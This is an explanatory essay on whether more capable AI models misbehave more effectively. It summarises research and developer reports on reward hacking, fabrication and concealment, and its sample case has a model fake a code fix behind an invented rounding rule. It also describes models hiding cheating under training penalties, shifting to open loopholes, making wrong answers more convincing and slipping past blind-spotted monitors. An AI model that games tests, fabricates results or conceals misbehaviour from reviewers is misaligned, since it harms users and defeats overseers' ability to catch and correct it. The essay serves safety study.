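# Whether more capable AI models misbehave more effectively

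## What the argument says and the terms it uses

AI models sometimes cheat on the tasks people give them, make up results, or hide that they have broken a rule. Developers and researchers often measure how frequently this happens. Competence amplification is the claim that each act of misbehavior becomes more effective as models become more capable, even if such acts become no more frequent. If that is right, a new model could cheat no more often than the model it replaces and still do more harm. Misbehavior here means any action by a model that its user or developer did not want and would object to if they saw it.

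Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix the code that calculates an online shop's refunds. One automated test fails, and correct code would make it pass. A weak model fails to find the fault, deletes the test and reports that all the tests pass. Anyone who looks through the list of changes will see the deletion. The programmer restores the test and loses perhaps an hour.

A strong model given the same job also fails to find the fault. It leaves the test alone and adds a few lines that return the right refund for exactly the amounts in the test, with a comment above them about a rounding rule for older orders. No such rule exists, but shops do have rules like that, and the reviewer approves the change. The shop then pays out wrong refunds until a customer or an accountant complains.

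Each model cheated once, on one task, so they would score the same on a count of cheating. But only the strong model's cheating got past the reviewer and cost the shop money. The general claim is that if two models misbehave equally often, the more capable one succeeds more often, does more damage when it succeeds, and gets caught less often.

### Terms

Capability is how well a model can do difficult tasks, regardless of how it tends to behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities in much the same way and distinguishes them from alignment, which it defines as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The argument needs this distinction because, without it, calling a model both "better aligned" and "more dangerous" would be a contradiction.

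The misbehavior rate is the share of tasks on which a model attempts misbehavior, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route that the task's designer did not intend, and both models in the refund example did it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for outputs that score well. The score only stands in for what the designer wants, and a model can learn to raise the score without doing what it stands for. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers a wide range of such behavior, from chat models that flatter their users to agents that tamper with software tests. (An agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps with little human help.)

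Fabrication is presenting invented results, sources or completed steps as real. Concealment is acting so that nobody will notice the misbehavior. The weak model fabricated only its report and did not try to conceal its misbehavior. The strong model invented a rounding rule, which was both fabrication and concealment. These terms describe what a model did and whether people would object, not what, if anything, it intended.

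Many recent models are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. This text, also called the chain of thought, is valuable to investigators because it sometimes contains an explicit plan to cheat. Drawing on earlier studies, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that reasoning models have brought subtler forms of reward hacking, with more severe consequences because the models can act on their own in coding and other interactive settings.

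A transcript is the full record of what a model read, reasoned, wrote and did in one session. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, summarizing what it learned about the model's abilities and risks from transcripts and tests. System cards contain evidence that nobody outside the company could gather, but the company that writes them also sells the model. Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. It makes all of this evidence harder to interpret, because a model could behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

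### Frequency and effectiveness

Competence amplification is different from the claim that stronger models misbehave more often, and evidence for one does not settle the other. If a new model cheats on two tasks in a hundred and its predecessor cheated on four, the claim about frequency is false for that pair, but the rates do not show which model's cheating was harder to catch. They would not show this if cheating had increased, either.

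The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) states that as agents become more capable, they get better at finding subtle flaws in the mechanisms that reward them, which makes reward hacking worse. This could happen in two ways that are easily confused. Finding more flaws gives a model more chances to cheat, which raises the rate of cheating, while finding subtler flaws lets it cheat in ways that people are less likely to catch.

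A model's capability affects how often it misbehaves, so most measurements can't separate frequency from effectiveness as cleanly as the definitions do. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played series of the word game Wordle in which a hidden route to the solution was available, and they often needed several games to discover and use it. A model that never cheats may be restrained, or it may have failed to find the route.

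### Anthropic's statement of the argument

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains the clearest statement of competence amplification. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners in April 2026, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company called it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure, but wrote in the same passage that the model likely posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date". On tests that isolate what a model is inclined to do, every version of Mythos Preview looked safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the added risk to the model's greater capability and the new uses that capability makes possible.

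"Greatest" is a comparison with earlier Claude models. Anthropic's companion *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its method incorporates the argument. A model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed, so Anthropic assessed the two separately.

Anthropic compared two mountaineering guides to explain how both judgments could hold. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts. Greater skill and scope can add more risk than greater caution removes.

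The comparison works only because the two guides climb different mountains. On the same slope, anyone would rather follow the seasoned one. So the extra danger in the story comes from what people ask of a skilled guide, and they could in principle ask for less. Nor does either guide hide anything from the clients, so the story leaves out the part of competence amplification that the refund example turns on. Anthropic's literal account, which follows the comparison, covers more ground. It gives three routes from capability to risk:

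- **Greater harm per failure.** When a more capable model acts on a bad aim, or on a dangerous misunderstanding of a request, it can do more damage. Anthropic thought this especially true of Mythos Preview because of its strength in cybersecurity.
- **Methods that users find harder to follow.** A capable model with complex tools will often choose a way of working that the average user finds less intuitive, and a casual check then reveals less. This holds for honest work as well, so oversight can weaken without any concealment.
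- **More autonomy and less supervision.** People can productively give a capable model more freedom and more powerful access, and they then have a natural incentive to watch it less closely.

The last of these concerns people as much as models, and Anthropic reported doing it. As Mythos Preview proved reliable, staff used it more broadly, often with more access and less frequent human interaction than they had given earlier models. The list omits greater success at misbehavior, but Anthropic wrote in the *Alignment Risk Update* that the model's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity made it more capable of working around restrictions.

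Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, call the guide comparison faulty because it treats the risk as a matter of trust between an expert and a client who chose the adventure, and because it makes software sound like a person. They prefer the comparison of a commercial aircraft, in which the public are the passengers and AI is the engine and to some extent the plane. This is a fair complaint about who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it, but it does little to weaken the argument. A failure in a more powerful aircraft with more people aboard is also worse, and the passengers are even less able than the climbers to check what is going on.

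A harder objection is to the term "best-aligned". In *Claude Mythos* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the most aligned model so far could also be the one whose failures are most dangerous, but he distinguished looking aligned from being aligned. He argued that a model as capable as Mythos Preview has both the incentive and the ability to look aligned. If so, part of the improvement on Anthropic's measures might come from the model's competence. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found no sign of coherent hidden goals. This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, since Anthropic also wrote that the model's competence made its fabrications harder to spot in transcripts, though still detectable.

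### The better-judgment view

An obvious reply to the refund example is that a strong model would have found the fault. This is the core of the rival view, that capability brings better judgment and so less misbehavior. A more capable model is better at working out what people want, including what they never wrote down. In the example, the programmer cares about the refunds, and the test matters only as a check on them. A more capable model can also usually do the work honestly, so it gains little from a shortcut. And it can predict more of the consequences of cheating, such as angry customers and the hours somebody will spend tracing the error. On this view, much of what looks like dishonesty in weak models is incompetence, and it should fade as models improve.

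*SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on long tasks, comparing their scores on tests they could see with their scores on tests held back from them. Strong and weak models alike came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the strong ones did much better on the held-back tests. The researchers concluded that stronger models are better at inferring the intention behind a test and rely less on brittle code written to fit it, although even the strongest still scored somewhat lower on the held-back tests. A weak model can also fail a held-back test without cheating, by writing poor code, so the result probably reflects skill as well as restraint.

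The record of successive releases has encouraged optimists too. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), alignment researcher Jan Leike recalled worrying signs in early models with heavy reinforcement learning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to hack test cases and the high rates of deception OpenAI's o1 showed in evaluations. Leike nonetheless judged that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Mythos Preview, which was much more capable and scored better for behavior, fits this account and Anthropic's equally well. But the trend doesn't show that the models' judgment caused the improvement, because developers also change how they train their models. Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview's training at several points to address its bad behavior.

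The two views can both be true about frequency. A model may misbehave half as often as its predecessor and still do more harm in total, if each act does more than twice the damage. The views disagree about how severe the remaining misbehavior will be. If a capable model foresees consequences, it should avoid the worst acts first, so those that remain should be minor. Anthropic's description of the final Mythos Preview gives this some support: the model still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, but the company had not seen it misbehave as severely as earlier versions did.

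People give stronger models harder work, which counts against the idea that these models have less need of shortcuts. A model that fixes refund code easily will eventually get a task at the edge of its ability, where cheating helps again. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found that cheating generally fell as models solved more of the problems, but could not rule out that it had only moved to harder tasks.

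### The models in order of release

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in 2024, o3 and o4-mini in spring 2025, and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5.4 followed in 2026, and later GPT models have higher numbers. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet between o1 and o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 came out in early 2026, followed by Mythos Preview and then Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Opus models are larger and more capable than its Sonnet models, which are cheaper.

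Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its strongest model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, as the company explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so findings about how one behaves are usually relevant to the other. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

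| Released in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The change from "very low" to "low" in September raised the risk rating. Anthropic attributed it to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a measured decline in the new model's behavior. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the November models still belonged at "low". Newer models have not always behaved better. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

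## How rate, skill and detection combine into harm

Whether a stronger model does more harm than its predecessor depends on several quantities at once. A short formula shows how they combine:

H = N × p × s × (1 − d) × h

- **H** is the expected harm over some period, in any unit that suits the case, such as hours of lost work or dollars of wrong refunds.
- **N** is the number of tasks people give the model.
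- **p** is the misbehavior rate, or attempts at misbehavior per task.
- **s** is the success rate, the share of those attempts that achieve what they aim at, such as getting faulty code through its tests.
- **d** is the detection rate, the share of misbehavior that people or monitoring systems catch before it does harm. The share that gets through is 1 − d.
- **h** is the harm per act, the average damage done by one successful, uncaught act of misbehavior.

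This illustrative model shows which quantities matter and how far each has to move, but it can't predict what a real AI model will do. It counts misbehavior caught in time as harmless, although the programmer in the refund example lost an hour to it. It also gives the same result for a thousand trivial losses as for one disaster of the same total size, a common objection to defining risk as probability times magnitude. The average is therefore a poor guide when a single act could be ruinous.

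Anthropic's three routes from capability to risk fit these terms fairly well. Greater harm per failure raises h, and methods that users find harder to follow lower d. More autonomy and less supervision changes several terms together. Less supervision lowers d, more powerful access raises h, and broader use raises N. The company's remark that Mythos Preview's engineering skill helps it work around restrictions concerns s. None of this involves p. In these terms, competence amplification is the claim that s, 1 − d and h grow with capability.

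The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar "amplification effect". As models become more capable and more widely used, a shortcut that looks harmless in a controlled test can become a massive failure in complex real work. In the formula, this means N and h grow. The survey proposes this as part of a hypothesis and doesn't measure it.

Anthropic uses a coarser version of this arithmetic in its Risk Report of August 2026, which covers only catastrophic harm. The report multiplies the probability that some kind of misalignment occurs by the expected harm if it does, and then by the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. The LessWrong post *Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model* (2026) lists Anthropic's ratings for these factors. The company rated the probability high for kinds of misalignment it already knows about, because it had seen examples. Its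 case for low risk there depends on the other two factors, which are the ones that would get worse if competence amplification is right. For some kinds it has not yet seen, its case rests partly on the claim that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and current models aren't capable enough, which becomes a weaker argument as models become more capable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that formulas like this are accounting identities, true by definition but of doubtful use if nobody can measure the factors. The objection also applies to the five-term formula. Even without measurements, though, the formula can show how much p would have to improve to offset given changes in the other factors.

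### Two models with the same misbehavior rate

Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each do 10,000 tasks and misbehave on 2% of them. All the numbers are invented.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at misbehavior (N × p) | 200 | 200 |
| Success rate (s) | 20% | 60% |
| Successful attempts | 40 | 120 |
| Detection rate (d) | 90% | 60% |
| Successful and uncaught | 4 | 48 |
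| Harm per act (h) | 1 | 3 |
| Expected harm (H) | 4 | 144 |

The stronger model does 36 times as much harm because three smaller differences multiply. Three times as many of its attempts succeed, the share that gets past the checks is four times as large, and each act that gets through does three times the damage.

To find the rate at which the stronger model would do no more harm than the weaker one, set its expected harm equal to 4:

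10,000 × p × 0.6 × 0.4 × 3 = 4, so p = 4 / 7,200, or about 0.06%.

To do no more harm than the weaker model, the stronger model must misbehave about 36 times less often, going from 200 attempts in 10,000 tasks to five or six. Halving its rate would still leave it 18 times as harmful as the weaker one. If both models do the same number of tasks, the stronger one does less harm only if its misbehavior rate falls by a larger factor than s × (1 − d) × h rises. For comparison, Anthropic reported that behaviors related to deception fell by somewhat more than half from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

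The figure of 36 depends on all three terms getting worse together. If capability changes only some of them, the stronger model has much less to make up:

| What gets worse | Required fall in the misbehavior rate | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate only | 3-fold | 0.67% |
| Success rate and harm per act | 9-fold | 0.22% |
| Success rate and detection rate | 12-fold | 0.17% |
| All three | 36-fold | 0.06% |

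A threefold fall in the rate of misbehavior between two releases seems achievable. A 36-fold fall would be much harder, so much of the disagreement is about whether misbehavior by more capable models is harder to detect and does more harm per act.

Modest gains in reliability can triple a model's success rate at misbehavior. Suppose a piece of misbehavior takes ten steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time succeeds on about 20% of its attempts (0.85 to the tenth power). At 95% per step, it succeeds on about 60%. The same arithmetic applies to honest work, so a developer can't easily make a model more reliable at honest work without also making its misbehavior more likely to succeed.

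Harm depends on the share of misbehavior that people miss, so small changes in the detection rate matter a great deal when the rate is high. A fall from 99% to 96% would look like noise on a chart of detection rates, but it quadruples the harm, just as a fall from 90% to 60% does.

### What auditors can measure

Nobody observes p directly. Auditors who read transcripts count only the misbehavior they recognize, which is p × d if they catch the same share as the checks in the example. They would find misbehavior on 1.8% of the weaker model's tasks (2% × 90%) and 1.2% of the stronger model's (2% × 60%). A developer could publish both figures in good faith and announce that misbehavior had fallen by a third. But the true rate would still be 2%, so the apparent drop would come entirely from worse detection, and the harm would be 36 times as great.

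Dividing the observed rate by d corrects for missed cases, but it requires an independent estimate of d. Auditors can get one by planting known cases of misbehavior among ordinary transcripts and counting how many their colleagues or software find. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones. If auditors can think only of clumsy cheats to plant, they may conclude that they catch 90% of cases when they catch only 60% of the real ones. They would then correct an observed rate of 1.2% to about 1.3%, when the true rate is 2%.

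This difficulty affects Anthropic's own case for low risk. According to *Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model*, the most important claim in the August report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine human efforts to evaluate and control them. Many of the report's later claims treat the absence of observed misbehavior as evidence that little occurs. That inference depends on good detection and is nearly worthless without it. Mowshowitz thought the claim about covert capabilities was probably true for now but expected it to become less so. He also pointed out that the evidence for it came from evaluations, where a model with such abilities might recognize that it was being tested and change its behavior.

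Anthropic's partial answer is that a model inclined to misbehave would probably do so many times, some of those attempts would happen where monitoring exists, and catching one can be enough to start a fix. If each attempt has an independent chance d of detection, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. Even with d as low as 1%, 200 attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one catch, so a developer could miss nearly all of them and still learn that there was a problem.

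The weak point is the assumption that each case has an independent chance of being detected. If a monitoring system has a blind spot for one kind of misbehavior, it will miss the two-hundredth case for the same reason it missed the first. Mowshowitz raised a related doubt, that the dangerous kind of misalignment might not stand out from the kinds that developers already detect and tolerate. Repetition therefore makes misbehavior much easier to catch when people sometimes recognize it, but helps little when it looks like good work every time.

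### What training removes and what it leaves

Developers also use what they catch to change the model, which can change the mix of misbehavior that remains. Suppose a model has 100 ways of hacking its tasks, 50 clumsy and 50 subtle, and auditors catch 45 of the clumsy ones and 10 of the subtle ones. If training then removes exactly those 55, 5 clumsy hacks and 40 subtle ones remain.

Training has more than halved the number of hacks, but a second audit would make the improvement look much larger than it is. If each remaining hack were as likely to be detected as before, the auditors would find between 12 and 13 hacks instead of 55, a fall of 77%. The number they miss would fall by only 28%, from 45 to between 32 and 33. Their overall detection rate would drop from 55% to 28%, even though neither the model's ability nor the auditors' effort had changed.

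The mix of clumsy and subtle hacks also affects how accurate the formula is. Suppose every hack succeeds, and a clumsy one does one unit of harm while a subtle one does three. Before training, the uncaught clumsy hacks do 5 units of harm and the uncaught subtle ones do 120, for a total of 125. Multiplying the number of hacks by the average share that goes uncaught (45%, since 55% are detected) and the average harm of all hacks (two units) gives only 90. The formula is exact if h is the average harm of the acts that get through, as defined above. But researchers tend to measure success, detection and harm in separate tests, and multiplying those results will understate the total if the acts that are hardest to catch are also the most harmful.

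The example assumes that training removes only what auditors catch. Training might do better than that if a model punished for clumsy cheating stops cheating altogether, or worse if the model learns to cheat subtly instead. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (OpenAI, 2025) found that penalizing the visible signs of cheating can hide them while leaving much of the cheating in place (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

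Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, observed a simpler kind of replacement. They trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on competitive programming problems, using tests with three deliberate loopholes. One let the model return an object that counted as equal to any correct answer. Once the model had learned to cheat, they trained copies of it, each with two of the three loopholes closed. The copies kept cheating but shifted to the loophole that remained open, which accounted for 85% to 91% of each copy's hacks.

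Another copy continued training on complete tests that gave no reward for cheating, and its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3% of solutions. The researchers checked the solutions against the complete tests, so the fall was not due to hacks going unnoticed. But when they asked the model about sample solutions, it could still explain how a wrong answer would pass the flawed tests about as often as before. When they brought the flawed tests back, hacking returned to a sustained 25% within 22 training steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

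A model's misbehavior rate, p, can therefore fall while its skill at misbehaving, s, does not. The rebound needed fresh training on flawed tests, which a model already in use would not normally get, so the result is more a reason to worry about the next round of training than about the finished model. It also comes from one fairly small model and three loopholes that the researchers built themselves.

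### Where capability could reduce harm

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that greater capability increases harm. Any of the terms could also change in the opposite direction, and the formula would then show harm falling as capability rises.

The better-judgment view is mainly a prediction that p will fall as models improve. If the stronger model's rate fell to 0.5%, while detection and harm per act stayed at the weaker model's levels, its expected harm would be 3 (10,000 × 0.5% × 60% × 10% × 1). That is less than the weaker model's 4, despite the tripled success rate. But Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 showed that a fall of that size isn't guaranteed.

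The usual reply is that people give stronger models harder tasks. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks well within its ability and 11% of tasks at the edge of it. If one task in ten is at the edge for a weaker model, its overall rate is 2%. If only one in a hundred is at the edge for a stronger model, its rate is 1.1%. But once users notice how good the stronger model is, they give it harder work until one task in ten is at the edge again, and its rate returns to 2%. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks would still show a fall from 2% to 1.1%. Harder tasks also tend to matter more and take longer to review, so h would probably rise and d would probably fall.

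This reply assumes that users raise the difficulty of tasks about as fast as capability grows, and that the model is still inclined to cheat when honest work fails. The second assumption is more doubtful. Harder tasks will bring the cheating back if a model has stayed honest only because honesty was easy, but not if it has understood that the programmer would rather hear "I couldn't fix this" than receive a fake fix. The better-judgment view depends on the model having understood this. Good behavior on tasks the model can already solve is weak evidence that it has, because it has little to gain from cheating on them.

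More capable models may also raise d, because people can use them to check work. Detection depends on the gap between the model doing the work and its reviewer, human or AI, and better reviewers could close that gap. In the example, returning the detection rate to 90% would reduce the required fall in the misbehavior rate from 36-fold to 9-fold. If p stayed at 2%, detection would have to reach about 98.9% to cancel the other changes by itself. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it wrote that its monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6, so at least one developer was trying to raise d along with capability.

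A strong reviewer may miss the same things as the model it reviews, though, particularly if both had similar training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that models and the systems that score them adapt to each other during training and often preserve shared blind spots. In its example, a flawed evaluator gives the same score to a valid proof and a wholly fabricated argument. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spots won't help. People also have to run the checks, and they have less reason to when a model is nearly always right.

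Harm per act is the term users can control most directly. A highly capable model that can suggest changes to a payment system but can't make them does little damage until somebody accepts a bad suggestion. If permissions stay fixed, harm per act might hardly rise with capability. The competence argument depends on people widening a model's access as it improves, or on the model getting around the limits they set.

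Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos Preview suggests that fixed permissions are hard to maintain. The company considered serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It was more concerned about models that routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Developers can choose not to give models this much autonomy, but it is much of the reason to build more capable ones. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls at Anthropic, but it still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company assessed, and Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out any of its risk scenarios based on limited access alone.

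### An early experiment with stronger agents

Before language models became capable agents, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when a stronger agent pursues a flawed goal. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in an Atari game and in simulations of highway traffic, a Covid-19 epidemic and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient. They rewarded each agent for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and then scored its behavior by the real goal. They made the agents stronger mainly by giving their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters. In some of the simulations they also tried longer training, finer control or better information.

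Stronger agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the real goal. Performance on the real goal dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those the drop came with a sudden change in behavior at a certain agent size. In one traffic simulation, the researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents let their cars merge from a ramp onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. Larger agents kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway held many more cars than the ramp, but the passengers on the ramp could not complete their commutes. The smaller agents' behavior gave little warning of this.

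The other four proxies did not produce such a drop. In the Atari game, the researchers rewarded agents for keeping a plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the real goal. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and collected more points, so the proxy and the real goal improved together. Some agents also kept the plane safe by using a bug that froze it at the start of the level. Greater skill did damage only where the proxy and the real goal diverged and the agent was good enough to reach that point.

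These experiments measured something close to total harm. Their results don't separate how often an agent exploited its goal from how much damage each exploit did, and they don't bear on detection because no one was reviewing the agents' work. The agents also had no way to exercise better judgment. The traffic agent, for example, had no instruction saying that commuters wanted to get home and no information about people from which to infer it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and the better-judgment view depends on that advantage.

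## Experiments on whether people notice a capable model's errors

Researchers can measure how often people miss a model's errors by showing them answers whose correctness is already known and recording the share of wrong answers they accept. Auditors looking for real misbehavior can't measure this, because they don't know how many cases they have missed. Where a human reader is the only check, the share of wrong answers accepted is an estimate of 1 − d in the formula. If competence amplification is right, this share should rise as models become more capable.

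Most of these experiments study persuasive error rather than deliberate deception. In a persuasive error, a model that is neither instructed nor trying to mislead readers gives a wrong answer they find convincing. In deliberate deception, a model presents a claim as true despite having evidence that it is false or baseless, as Mythos Preview did when it submitted proofs it knew to be wrong. Readers who see only the finished answer often can't tell the two apart, so experiments on ordinary errors are also evidence about how easily fabrications escape notice. They may understate the problem, though, because a deceptive model could deliberately put false claims where reviewers rarely look.

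### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People in a hurry sometimes approve answers that only look right. If the reward model learns to score such answers highly, the first model can get high scores for wrong answers, which is a form of reward hacking.

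The experiment used two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

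The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built for this task and another with a reward model trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for the programming task. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the students in a pilot study, who had checked each program with two or three simple tests.

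| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Training hardly improved the answers themselves. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often judges accepted wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. That share rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, far less than the fourfold rise in the invented example of two models. If nothing else changed, a 33% to 38% fall in the number of wrong answers would offset this rise.

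The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not trying less hard. Before training, the reading model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, and an argument could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing, including statistics that one judge cited as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students gave up on reading them and relied on their tests, but wrong programs could pass every one of those tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written after training passed only 27% of the full set of tests, against 58% for the one written before, yet the judge accepted it and rejected the other.

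Each comparison in this experiment used a single small model, with 7 billion parameters, before and after training, and the model's capability barely changed. The experiment shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming better at the task. It does not show that more capable models are more convincing. Nobody told the model to deceive, and the researchers regarded the effect as unintended. When they rewarded actual correctness instead of apparent correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled judges far less often.

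The researchers also tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, the method had almost perfectly spotted flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write such code in response to a secret trigger. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than guessing, so its success with planted deception did not carry over to persuasive errors.

### The dispute over the reading task

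Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reading task had been close to impossible during training. The software cut each story down to its first few hundred tokens, which they estimate left 86% to 88% of the questions without enough information to answer them. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could not have identified correct answers. Under those conditions, the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly and could only get better at sounding right.

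The critics then reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

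The critics didn't repeat the study with human judges, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. The software had also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming result, in a version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The original team replied in the same document that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

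The judges did accept more of the trained model's wrong answers, whatever made those answers convincing. But the critique makes it doubtful that careful developers would produce the same effect through ordinary training, at least in reading tasks. The critics accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

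The rerun also partly supports the better-judgment view. Once the model could find the right answer, rewarding it for approval made it more accurate. When it had no way to succeed honestly, it turned to persuasion instead. A strong model is in the same situation when users keep giving it work at the edge of its ability.

### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared 32 models that varied in capability as well as training. The models came from three families: OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM. The tasks included addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging an agenda. The researchers sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included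 refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

Larger and more heavily trained models answered more questions correctly. They also avoided fewer questions, but many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. To separate the effects of size and training, the researchers used nine LLaMA and BLOOM models available both with and without training to follow instructions. This training greatly reduced avoidance and increased wrong answers. Size had a separate effect. Among responses that were not correct, the proportion that were wrong instead of avoidant grew with the computing power used to build the model.

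Much of the early models' avoidance was output that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than caution. Still, garbled text shows users that something has failed, which a plausible wrong answer does not.

The team also asked volunteers to label the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. They typically mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for correct ones, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. Zhou and colleagues found that people reliably caught errors only in easy additions and in a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check. People could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to the hard ones.

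That last finding matters because users tend to ask harder questions as a model improves. The researchers showed that scale and training replaced obvious failures with ones that people have to catch. They didn't establish that a stronger model's individual errors are harder to spot, because they analyzed missed errors by the difficulty of the question, not by the model that answered. They didn't instruct the models to deceive, and they treat the wrong answers as overconfident errors.

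These results are dated, because the newest model in the study is from 2023 and none of the models used external tools or later reasoning methods. Most of the participants were also not experts. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same faults in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models. The examples show that the faults persisted, but not how common they were. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported that GPT-4o and DeepSeek overstated research results in their summaries more than older chatbots did.

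Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggested that AI tools might be making things up less often while users miss the remaining errors, which are phrased in polished, confident language. The article added that people might stop checking facts once the tools are accurate often enough. This is a journalist's assessment, not an experiment, but it describes how users could catch a smaller share of errors as the tools make fewer of them.

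### Political persuasion and accuracy

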